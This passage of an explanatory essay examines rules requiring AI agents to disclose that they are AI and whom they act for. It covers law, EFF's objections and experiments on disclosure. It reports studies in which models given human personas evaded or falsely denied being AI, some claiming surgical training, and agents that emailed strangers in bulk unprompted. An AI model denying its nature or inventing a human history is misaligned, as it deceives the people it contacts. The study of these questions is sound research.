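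Another reply is that the evidence comes from unusual people. Sebo studies AI consciousness, Smith and Horgan write for the public, and Schneier is a well-known security expert. Agents can easily find their addresses and have an obvious subject to raise with them. Even among such people, the number of emails varies widely. Futurism received a dozen or so in six weeks, or about two a week, which would take two minutes to read at 60 seconds each, in an inbox that Tangermann describes as already chaotic. Emails also seem to have reached less prominent people, such as JayJay and the Mastodon volunteers, but it is unclear how often. These accounts can't support an estimate of the burden on the general public, but they show that one person can receive dozens of emails in a week from agents on a single platform, apparently without anybody planning it.

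Some recipients also found the contact interesting or harmless. Horgan answered Wren, and Schneier published both of his emails in full. Toby Walsh, who had proposed in 2015 that AI systems identify themselves, was amused when an iLands agent offered him a portrait for $20, saying the money would help it survive. JayJay called the two sales pitches relevant and brief, and thought agents might sometimes make introductions that would not otherwise happen. A ban on all such contact would have stopped these emails as well as the ones to Sebo.

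Useful messages could save recipients more time than the others take up. If one email in forty saved its reader an hour, a person who spent 40 minutes on all forty would save 20 minutes overall. The iLands agents' messages do not seem to have been nearly that useful. Chen told *Nature* that she knew of no successful collaboration between an agent and a researcher, and one agent offered Koebler a news tip that AI agents were selling things but almost nobody was buying them.

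## The case against a legal duty to disclose

Some civil-liberties groups and legal scholars oppose a general duty to disclose, although few mind agents identifying themselves. When Google promised in 2018 that Duplex would identify itself, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed the promise because people could then adjust how they responded. But it objected to a law that would require the same label on every bot. Opponents argue that such laws burden harmless speech, expose people who need anonymity, and become hard to apply when a person and a program write together.

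### Whose speech a label would burden

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech or compel it. A tenant who tells an agent to demand her deposit back is making that demand herself, even if she never sees the wording. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, argue that distance between a person and a program's output should not reduce the Amendment's protection of that output. They add that the Amendment also protects people who want to read what bots write, and they report a rough consensus among scholars that it covers automated speech.

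The argument is weaker for agents that nobody directs. Lamo and Calo cite the law professor Stuart Benjamin, who would withdraw protection once machines act so independently that their creators no longer direct the substance of their messages. Wren, the iLands agent that offered John Horgan a report for $30, said that no human directed its work. If that is true, it is hard to name a person whose message a label would alter, though Horgan might still claim a right to receive the message.

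Courts have not settled how far First Amendment protection extends. According to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), when a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to her son, a federal court refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) argues that chatbots have much weaker protection than social media and that legislatures may impose transparency requirements on them.

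### Which test a bot label would face

Whether a disclosure law survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on how strictly a court reviews it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a law dictating what someone must say normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts often use the *Central Hudson* test, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. Under that test, the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not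 unduly burdensome.

An AI label on a sales pitch should pass the *Zauderer* test because it states a fact, takes one line and helps the recipient judge the offer. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff rejected a challenge to a similar label in New York, where sellers must tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A retail trade group argued that the label made algorithms sound dangerous. Rakoff called this speculation and noted that sellers remained free to defend the practice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025). The retailers appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for strict scrutiny in a supporting brief, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief National Retail Federation v. James Second Circuit* (2026).

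A court in California might review a disclosure duty more strictly. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block a state law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. A broad ruling on xAI's appeal could also endanger simpler disclosure laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A bot label would still be easier to defend than a training-data summary, because it corrects one specific misunderstanding in a few words.

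Neither of the lenient tests would apply to the thank-you note to Rob Pike or the demand for a deposit, because neither message sells anything. A state could instead defend a label as a rule about the manner of speech, like a limit on the volume of a concert. Such rules must apply regardless of subject. Lamo and Calo point out that a duty on all bots would meet this requirement but would cover so many harmless bots that no single public interest would justify it. A duty limited to sales and elections would fit its purpose better, they add, but it would single out subjects, so courts would review it as compelled speech.

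The best reply is to accept that review and limit the duty to commercial contact, where the standard is lower. The duty would then cover the iLands sales pitches and an agent haggling over a car, but not the email to Pike. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review on California's BOT Act, recommends widening the Act's commercial part and removing its express targeting of political content.

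For political messages, the main precedent is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned campaign literature without the name and address of whoever issued it. The ruling is a serious obstacle to principal disclosure, such as a law requiring an agent to name the private citizen behind an email about a local referendum. It doesn't directly block identity disclosure, because an agent that tells a voter it is an AI reveals nobody's name. Lamo and Calo note, however, that the Court has upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertisements.

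Federal courts have recently ruled against some laws requiring AI labels in politics. One court struck down a California law on AI-altered election content, finding that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke", according to AEI, a think tank. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 another federal judge barred Montana from enforcing a similar law against a former legislator and his political committee. These rulings are only modest evidence of how courts would treat a law requiring AI agents to identify themselves, because both laws concerned what the content showed, and the objection about satire would not apply to an ordinary canvassing email.

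### What EFF opposed in SB 1001

The first draft of the BOT Act, SB 1001, applied to undisclosed bots whether or not they were selling anything or seeking votes. In April, EFF (2018) wrote to the California Senate that the bill would discourage people from using bots for poetry, political speech and satire. It also argued that a label can harm a speaker as much as a ban if it makes everyone stop listening.

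This last point is more persuasive for people than for agents. Readers who discount a correctly labelled email are acting on a true fact, but a person whom a platform wrongly labels as a bot loses an audience for no good reason. The draft made such mistakes likely by giving platforms only 72 hours to check each reported account. EFF expected people to report their opponents as bots, and platforms to side with the accusers to avoid legal trouble, as they often do with copyright complaints. EFF (2018) added in a second letter in May that the bill would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

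Legislators then limited the bill to sales and votes, dropped the reporting system and narrowed the definition of a bot to exclude tools such as scheduled posts and holiday auto-replies. After the governor signed it, EFF called the result a "crucial victory" and expected other states to copy it.

EFF suggested that lawmakers ask why it matters that a bot is speaking instead of a person. For elections, it answered that bots can fake public support on a large scale. It did not think that mistaking a bot for a human was a sufficient harm in itself. Another possible answer is that people who receive unsolicited contact give time and trust to a stranger they take for a person. That harm doesn't require a mass campaign, but it is uncertain whether a court would find it serious enough to justify requiring a label outside commerce.

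Other opponents say that existing law is sufficient. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that fraud is still fraud whatever tool a person uses, and objects to blanket warnings on low-risk conversations with AI. Fraud law works well when somebody uses an agent to lie for money, but it would not have helped Laura Mack if the emails about her eviction date contained an honest mistake. Harassment law is also hard to apply when no person intended the thirtieth message.

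### Proving that you are human

A rule that requires only an AI label can still expose people's names when officials enforce it. Lamo and Calo imagine an anonymous Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician. The politician suspects it is a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who can find out only by identifying whoever runs the account. If a person wrote every post, they lose their anonymity despite having broken no law.

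In 2019 Lamo and Calo thought people could still prove they were human by holding a conversation, though they expected this to become harder. Agents now converse so well that a conversation proves little. Lamo and Calo also suggested that a trusted third party could certify that a human runs an account without revealing who, and that the law could punish people who falsely report someone as a bot to silence them.

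Placing the duty on providers, as the EU does, avoids much of the problem. A regulator can test a company's agent by telling it to write to a stranger and checking for the label, without learning who sent any real message. The regulator would still have to individually investigate anyone who runs a modified open-source agent at home.

Lamo and Calo also doubt that labels address the harms bots cause by acting in large numbers. Fake followers labeled as bots still make a politician look popular if people see the labels only when they check individual accounts. Jeff Sebo's forty emails raise a similar problem, since most of the burden came from their number. If a state justified a label mainly as a way to reduce that burden, a court could reasonably ask whether the label would do so.

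A final worry is that labels make automated speech easy to sort, and so easy for platforms or foreign governments to block entirely. But labels on unsolicited email are most useful for this same sorting. When recipients filter their own inboxes, nobody else loses a message, whereas an email company that deletes all labelled mail decides for all its users. Email companies could avoid this by leaving the choice to each recipient.

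### Principals with a reason to stay unnamed

The privacy objection applies mainly to a duty to disclose whom an agent is acting for. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute lists people who rely on anonymity or pseudonyms online for their safety or privacy, including journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence. An agent lets such people contact someone without using their own voice or address.

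Some people could lose a great deal if an agent gave their name, but nothing if it only said that it was an AI. A tenant may want to ask her neighbours whether their heating also fails, but fear that the landlord will retaliate if he sees the message. A patient may want to compare clinics' prices for a treatment she has told nobody about, and an employee may want to ask a reporter how to send documents safely. The patient could ring the clinics herself without giving a name, but if an agent with an artificial voice rings for her, US telephone rules require it to name whoever is responsible for the call.

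An intermediary could protect these people while keeping someone accountable. It would hold the principal's verified name, put its own name on the message, pass on replies and objections, and reveal the principal only if a court ordered it to. Google's price-checking calls, which announced that Google was calling on behalf of a user, came close to this arrangement.

Courts already have a procedure for deciding when to unmask anonymous speakers in defamation cases. Lamo and Calo explain that under the most common version, from the New Jersey case *Dendrite*, the plaintiff must notify the speaker, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to each side. If courts adapted this procedure to unsolicited contact, someone whom an agent had harassed for weeks might well obtain a name, but a landlord who wanted to know which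 tenant was asking about the heating would not.

The arrangement stops protecting anonymity if the intermediary's records leak. Courts also protect anonymity less when a grand jury demands a name. Lamo and Calo mention a Ninth Circuit ruling that let investigators of workplace fraud seek the identities of people who had reviewed their employers anonymously on Glassdoor. A whistleblower may therefore be right not to trust any intermediary.

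Lawmakers could instead make the duty depend on what the message asks for. A tenant who wants her deposit back eventually has to be named. Companies that sell things have little claim to anonymity, and US rules already require them to put a business name on many products. Someone who asks a single question has a much better claim, and the recipient can decline to answer a stranger.

### People who speak through software

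A disclosure requirement could harm people who use a synthetic voice because of a disability. If a woman types her side of a phone call and a program reads it aloud, an announcement that the voice is AI-generated would be true, but the person who answers may conclude that no human is calling and hang up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay warns that a law defining bots purely by automation could also cover voice-to-text programs. EFF pointed out that platforms that try to detect bots by typing rhythm or mouse movements could flag people who dictate.

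The usual reply is to propose an exemption. The one the FCC proposed in 2024 would cover calls to both landlines and mobiles, whatever technology the caller uses, according to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*. But Perkins Coie notes that exempt calls to home landlines could not contain unsolicited advertisements or serve a commercial purpose. A self-employed plumber who speaks through a speech generator would not be exempt when calling customers' home landlines about work.

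A definition based on who chooses the words would serve these callers better than one based on what produces the sound. The woman who types her side of the call would not need a label or an exemption, and she would not have to prove her disability. But some people rely on software to expand a few typed words into full sentences, and then it is less clear who chose the words.

### Who wrote an edited draft

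EFF uses the word "centaur" for an account that a person and a program run together. Under the BOT Act, the duty to disclose in such cases depends on how much of the account is automated, while the European Commission considers whether a person properly reviewed the text.

Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, has a stricter rule for documents filed in her court. Everyone who helped draft a filing must certify whether they used generative AI, and that a human checked any AI-drafted language for accuracy, "even if later edited by a human". In April 2026 Wang rejected a litigant's claim that the rule was unconstitutional compelled speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) argues that she was right because courts routinely require statements such as word-count certificates.

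The rule suits a court, where people already sign for what they file. If it applied to ordinary email, anyone who accepted a suggested sentence would have to label the whole message. Once most email carried the label, recipients could no longer use it to recognise messages that an agent had sent by itself.

A more useful test is whether a person decided to send this message to this recipient. A tenant makes that decision when she reads a draft and presses "send", even if she wrote none of it, but not when the agent sends a reminder while she is asleep. The provider's records could show whether she approved each email, but not whether she read it, and she could approve thirty in a minute without looking. She would then avoid the label, but could hardly deny that she chose to send those emails to her landlord.

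## Whether knowing that the sender is an AI changes how people respond

Supporters and opponents of mandatory disclosure both tend to assume that an AI label changes how recipients behave. Researchers have separately tested whether people engage with an AI that contacts them and how much it influences those who do. In telephone experiments, disclosure early in the call made some people hang up and others buy less. In conversations about politics, an AI label made no real difference to how much people changed their minds, but disclosing the AI's purpose did.

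### An AI label and a statement of purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct test of persuasion. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act began to apply, 1,500 UK adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because an earlier study had found AI especially persuasive on them. The researchers told the chatbot to win support with facts and evidence without revealing that goal, and they presented the conversation as campaign outreach. Participants gave their views on the policy before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

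The groups differed only in the screen shown around the conversation. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone and no information about which group a participant was in.

| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 points |
| An "AI generated" card before the chat and a banner during it | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same card and a similar banner, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

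The unlabelled and labelled groups differed by 0.06 points after adjustment for people's starting views, with a margin of about two points either way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any difference within 3.7 points as practically equivalent to none, so they could conclude that the label had no meaningful effect, rather than just that they had failed to detect one. The label also did not make the chatbot seem noticeably colder or more manipulative.

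Participants had noticed the label. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and 98% of the labelled group remembered the label afterwards. The likely explanation is that it told them nothing new. In the unlabelled group, 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 30% reported remembering a label although they had not been shown one.

People who saw the fuller disclosure learned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it was supposed to hide this aim. They were also shown the instructions. This disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's influence, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. About 15% openly disagreed with the chatbot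 at least once, compared with 7% or 8% in the other two groups.

They also thought less of the campaign. Compared with the group that saw only the AI label, they rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and their support for penalising it was 0.35 points higher. These differences are modest, and average acceptability stayed above the middle of the scale, but the AI label alone had no such effect. A campaign that uses a chatbot like this one therefore has little to lose from disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, but a good deal to lose from disclosing its purpose. Principals may readily accept a duty to make the first disclosure and still resist a duty to make the second.

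Not every statement of purpose would have such a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together, and an instruction to conceal is likely to put people on their guard by itself. They also cite research suggesting that disclosing an intention adds little when it is already obvious. A landlord who receives a demand for a deposit, for example, already knows what the sender wants. A statement of purpose would have told Rob Pike much more, because he could not have known about the agent's tally.

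If the chatbot's evidence was good, halving its influence also meant that some participants gave that evidence too little weight. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this drawback for governments and other institutions that might use chatbots to inform people.

### When people believe a human is writing

Almost everyone in the UK experiment knew they were talking to an AI. A label might matter more to people who, like Laura Mack, would otherwise assume the sender was human.

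In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave people policy messages labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

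In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people talk to an AI that argued against a belief they held. The researchers described it to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. The conversations weakened people's beliefs, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

These results make sense if people were responding to the arguments, because evidence about a tax or a conspiracy theory is equally good whoever presents it. The experiments did not test messages whose value depends on who sends them, such as a thank-you note or a promise of payment, so the results are consistent with the anger over the email to Pike.

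Earlier research was more divided. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI considered the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. The results may differ partly because researchers measured different things, since people can rate an AI's message poorly and still change their minds after reading it.

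### Why these experiments cannot show whether people would ignore an agent

Everyone in the UK experiment had agreed to take part in a survey and had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot before continuing. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card, five quit while it was on the screen. The dropout rate from the page before the cards onwards was 6.3% in the unlabelled group and 8.2% and 8.1% in the two groups that saw a disclosure, but these differences could easily be chance. People who learned the chatbot's purpose wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0.

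Somebody who receives an unexpected email can delete it as soon as they read "I am an AI". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their design cannot measure this choice. The label might have no effect on people who keep reading and still cause many others to stop. Measuring that requires studying contact that people are free to refuse, and most such evidence comes from telephone calls.

### Sales calls and a cooperation game in 2019

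The best-known result is from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not say they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

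Hang-ups explain only part of the fall. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were also curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities had not changed. This may be why the label mattered so much more than in the experiments on political views. A customer deciding on a financial product relies partly on the seller, while people can weigh a fact about a policy for themselves.

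Luo and colleagues found that companies could reduce the loss by disclosing later in the call. That suits the company better than the customer, who by then has already spent time that an earlier disclosure might have saved. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less strongly, so the 80% figure may be too high for people who now use chatbots every day.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Half played with a person and half with a bot. The researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot and misled the rest, to separate the effect of what people believed from the effect of how the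 partner played.

The bot was better than people at sustaining cooperation when participants thought it was human. When they knew it was a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which cancelled this advantage. The prejudice against the bot was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted through all 50, so playing with a well-behaved bot did not remove it. Telling 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human also made no difference.

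### Truck drivers, survey panels and job applicants

A larger field experiment found a much smaller loss than the one in the sales calls. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan worked with a Chinese freight platform whose chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers to offer them loads. The chatbot normally introduced itself as the company's dispatcher. When it began by saying that it was an "AI customer service", drivers were about 11 percentage points less likely to respond. The paper's online appendix shows no significant effect on how long the calls lasted or whether drivers wanted the load. The drivers had registered with the platform and might earn money from the call, so they had more reason to stay on the line than most people contacted by an unfamiliar agent. The disclosure was also unclear, because the chatbot then called itself the dispatcher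 as usual.

Xu and colleagues also tested a voice with "um"s and similar hesitations, much like those Google gave Duplex, and drivers responded to it more often. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* concludes that companies can therefore be honest and still get good results. The appendix supports this only in part. The hesitations raised the response rate enough to offset the drop caused by disclosure. Among calls with the full set of hesitations, however, disclosure still lowered the response rate by about 5.5 percentage points, although drivers were at least as interested in the loads.

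Surveys give a rough idea of how many people hang up when an AI identifies itself. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI called 104 members of a US survey panel in April 2025, and 70 answered. The AI said in its introduction that it was an AI and gave them the chance to end the call. Of the 70, 29 hung up before the first question, 11 left partway through, and 30 finished.

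The study had no human callers for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the 29 hung up because of the disclosure. Some may have hung up because the survey could run to 123 questions. But these people had completed paid surveys before and had not opted out of automated ones. About 40% of them still hung up during the introduction, so an agent calling strangers would probably lose a larger share.

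Companies' own figures are weaker evidence. Answering Service Care, which handles calls for businesses, reported on the International Franchise Association's website that callers abandon 4% of calls with a live human and up to nearly 25% of those with a disclosed AI. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison. The same article states that 22% of Americans would hang up immediately on an AI. But in the company's *Robots Reveal Yourself*, the 22% refers only to the 55% who react negatively when an AI identifies itself, which would be about 12% of everyone. Both percentages also come from what people said in a survey, and they may behave differently on a real call.

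People seem much more willing to talk to an AI when they want the conversation. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with an AI or with a human recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly and accepted offers at similar rates. But these applicants had applied for the job and were expecting an interview, so the results are not evidence that people would welcome an unsolicited call from an AI.

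### Promises made to a machine

Debt collection is closer to the landlord's situation, because the recipient owes money and would rather not hear from the caller. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly split a group of late borrowers in two. People called one half throughout, while an AI called the other half for the first four days of calls before people took over.

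Borrowers could easily tell that the AI's synthetic voice was not human, but they were no more likely to hang up on it within ten seconds than on a human caller. Their calls with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average, after adjusting for the time of day. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay on the same day. Those who promised the AI that they would pay were less likely to keep their word than those who promised a person. A landlord might similarly find it easy to tell a tenant's AI agent that the deposit is on its way and then not send it.

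A year later, borrowers who had first heard from the AI had still repaid about 1% less of the original late payment, and they were one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. Choi and colleagues checked whether other weak starts did the same damage, and found that first calls made by an inexperienced person or at a weekend did not. But even those human callers were far more effective than the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that the damage came from the caller being a machine.

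The study also did not vary whether borrowers were told that the caller was an AI. Borrowers heard both a machine's voice and its limited conversation, since the AI sorted their replies into seven categories and answered from scripts. A current agent would converse much better and might extract more promises, but it is uncertain whether people would feel any more bound by them.

People can respond better to a written message when the sender is an AI. Ma, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When is AI Superior to Human?*, ran a field experiment with text messages that reminded users of an on-demand service to pay. They varied whether the sender was an AI or a human and how much personal information the message contained. Repayment was highest when the sender was an AI and the message included some personal information but nothing that identified the user. The researchers suggest that such a message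 feels less intrusive but still puts some pressure on people. Debtors may also feel less embarrassed if a program contacts them about the debt than if a human stranger does.

### The missing experiment on repeated contact

No published experiment seems to have measured how much repeated contact people will tolerate from an agent that discloses it is an AI. Researchers have counted hang-ups, purchases and payments, but rarely complaints or requests to stop.

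The Chinese lender came close to creating the right conditions. It left its smallest debts with the AI. Nearly a year later, the AI was still calling borrowers with unpaid debts almost twice a day. The gap in repayments between the AI and human callers narrowed from nine percentage points after a month to about five after a year, and Choi and colleagues think the AI's persistence may have contributed. If so, repeated calls can benefit a principal, but that doesn't show that borrowers accepted them. The company used several phone numbers to keep borrowers from blocking it.

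Leybzon and colleagues rang the same panel members in two rounds, six weeks apart, up to five times in the first and six in the second. Among those who answered, the share who stayed past the introduction rose from 42% to 59%. The rise may not reflect growing tolerance, because the researchers had improved the AI's voice and understanding between rounds. They also made the first round of calls mostly at a weekend and the second on weekdays. In the truck-driver study, drivers were less likely to respond the more often the platform had apparently called them before. Xu and colleagues did not assign those earlier calls at random, so drivers who were harder to interest may have received more of them.

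*Justification for AI Use*, a trial that the University of Cologne registered in November 2025, was designed to test whether a small change in framing keeps customers engaged during automated outbound calls. The change could improve a single call, but the trial would not show how people react after many such calls.

Researchers could fill the gap with an experiment on people who agree to receive messages from unfamiliar senders over the next month, without knowing when or from whom. They would randomly assign each person to receive messages with no label, with an AI label, or with an AI label that also names the principal and states the purpose. They would also randomly cap the number of messages at one, five or thirty, making nine groups. Anyone who asked for the messages to stop would receive no more.

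The main result would be the stopping rate at each message:

stopping rate after message *k* = people who ask to stop after message *k* ÷ people who received message *k*

If disclosure makes contact more acceptable, the rate of requests to stop should be lower in the labelled groups, and still lower at the twentieth or thirtieth message. If the label mainly helps people recognise what they want to refuse, people in those groups should ask to stop sooner. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of people who ever ask to stop, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 in total. Xu and colleagues' study included more truck drivers than that.

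Some people would stop reading the messages without asking the sender to stop. To detect this, the researchers could finish by sending everyone a message worth opening, such as one offering a small refund. If people who had received thirty messages missed the refund more often than those who had received one, the earlier messages had harmed them even if they never complained. The researchers should also ask people in the unlabelled groups whether they had thought the sender was human. Otherwise they could repeat the problem in the UK experiment, where almost nobody learned anything new from the label.

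Among the people assigned thirty messages, half could receive all of them from one agent, and half could receive one from each of thirty agents. People may react differently when no single sender has been persistent, and Jeff Sebo's forty emails were closer to this second pattern.

A telephone study of this question would have to count how many calls reach a person as well as how many are made. *FEND* (2026) describes a random sample of 1,000 outbound AI calls, of which 48.1% reached a human, 44.6% reached voicemail or an answering machine, and 6.9% reached another AI. The last group is growing as phone makers introduce assistants that screen calls, so AI agents may increasingly identify themselves to other AIs.

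The experiment would probably overstate how much contact strangers will accept, because people who volunteer to hear from unfamiliar senders are probably more patient than those who never agreed to. Researchers could avoid this bias only by sending thirty unsolicited messages to people who had not consented.

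## Whether agents tell the truth and their principals can be found

In the experiments on disclosure, researchers controlled what people learned about the sender. But someone who gets an unexpected email has to rely on the agent, and on whoever wrote its instructions, for that information. If the agent claims to be human or gives a name that doesn't identify anyone, a disclosure rule helps only if somebody can discover this and find the principal.

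### Asking a model whether it is human

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested whether AI models admit to being AI when asked. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) used 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?" The researchers put each version to six models ten times under each of 35 sets of instructions, making 7,000 text cases per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next, and EVI from the voice-AI company Hume.

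As plain assistants, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, although EVI did so much less often. For most models, the rate fell below 50% when the instructions gave them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, even though the instructions did not ask them to hide anything. Telling a model to stay in character lowered the rate further. A deployer, who sets up the model for a particular use, could suppress disclosure almost entirely.

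Gausen and colleagues counted both evasive answers and false claims to be human as failures, so the models lied less often than the failure rate suggests. But a car dealer who gets an evasive answer still doesn't know whether they are bargaining with an AI. The researchers also tested two of the models in spoken conversations. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in writing, while EVI showed no consistent pattern, so a model's written answers don't reliably predict how it will behave on the telephone.

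The tests covered single questions in English, without any earlier conversation. An agent that has spent two weeks writing as "Sam" might be more truthful or less, and we can't tell which from these results.

The agents on iLands have names and personalities, but most still told recipients that they were AI. This may be because iLands presents its characters as AI agents, whereas the test gave the models a human identity. If so, a provider could let users name their agents freely and still forbid invented human life stories.

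### Questions that do not ask directly

Recipients rarely ask a stranger whether it is a machine. A car dealer, for example, is more likely to ask a buyer how long they have been looking. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) used questions of this kind to test sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asking how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned and what their limits were.

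The models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses when they had no persona or their instructions called them AI assistants, but in 36.2% when they were given a professional persona. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser persona and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and some models claimed to have attended medical school and trained in surgery.

None of Diep's questions directly asked whether the respondent was an AI, so the 36.2% measures how often models volunteered that they were. It does not show that they would have lied if asked. The instructions also gave the models a human career, so they had to depart from the role to tell the truth.

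Diep then added one sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions, telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A principal can therefore make an agent disclose much more often by adding one specific sentence, though the model still did not disclose that it was an AI in a third of its answers.

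### What providers' rules require

These results come from older models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the newest model in the UK study, Kimi K2 Thinking, came out in November 2025. Neither study tested Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and nobody seems to have published comparable results for models released in 2026. The newest models may well do better, since the EU's duty on providers took effect only in August 2026, after both sets of tests.

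Some providers' published rules are stricter than the behaviour in these tests. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, a business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. The word "sincerely" allows an exception for a user who has set up a role-play and knows the answer. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI applies to customers rather than to the model. It forbids them to pass off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive, so it depends on the customer's intent, much as California's BOT Act does.

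A company can also have other software label every email or announce every call, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the model. Gausen and colleagues point out that deployers can leave such labels out, so they want developers to train models to answer truthfully as well. They acknowledge that truthful answers don't help people who never think to ask, which was Laura Mack's problem. Recipients therefore need both labels and truthful answers.

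### A publicist who did not exist

Two cases from 2026 show how hard it can be to find out who is responsible for a message. In July a publicist called June Barton, apparently from a firm called VectorGuideHQ, emailed a journalist at Futurism to promote a wellness app called RiseGuide, and wrote again when she got no answer. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes how she discovered that Barton did not exist in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*.

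Barton's profile picture still carried the watermark of a website that generates faces with AI. The web address in her email redirected to Movchan Agency, a UK-based public relations firm. Barton was one of several invented publicists the firm used to pitch stories. RiseGuide's founder confirmed that the company worked with Movchan but said it had not known about the fake publicists.

The watermark, the redirect and the client's reply are good evidence that Barton was fictional, but they do not show that an AI wrote or sent the emails. If a Movchan employee wrote and sent them under a false name, a rule about AI senders would not cover them, even though the journalist would have been deceived in much the same way.

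The emails did name a real client. Under a rule that only required agents to disclose their principal, complaints might therefore have gone to RiseGuide, which had not approved the fake publicist, while Movchan stayed hidden behind a second company name. Harrison Dupré could identify the firm because it had left the redirect in place, which a more careful sender would have removed.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

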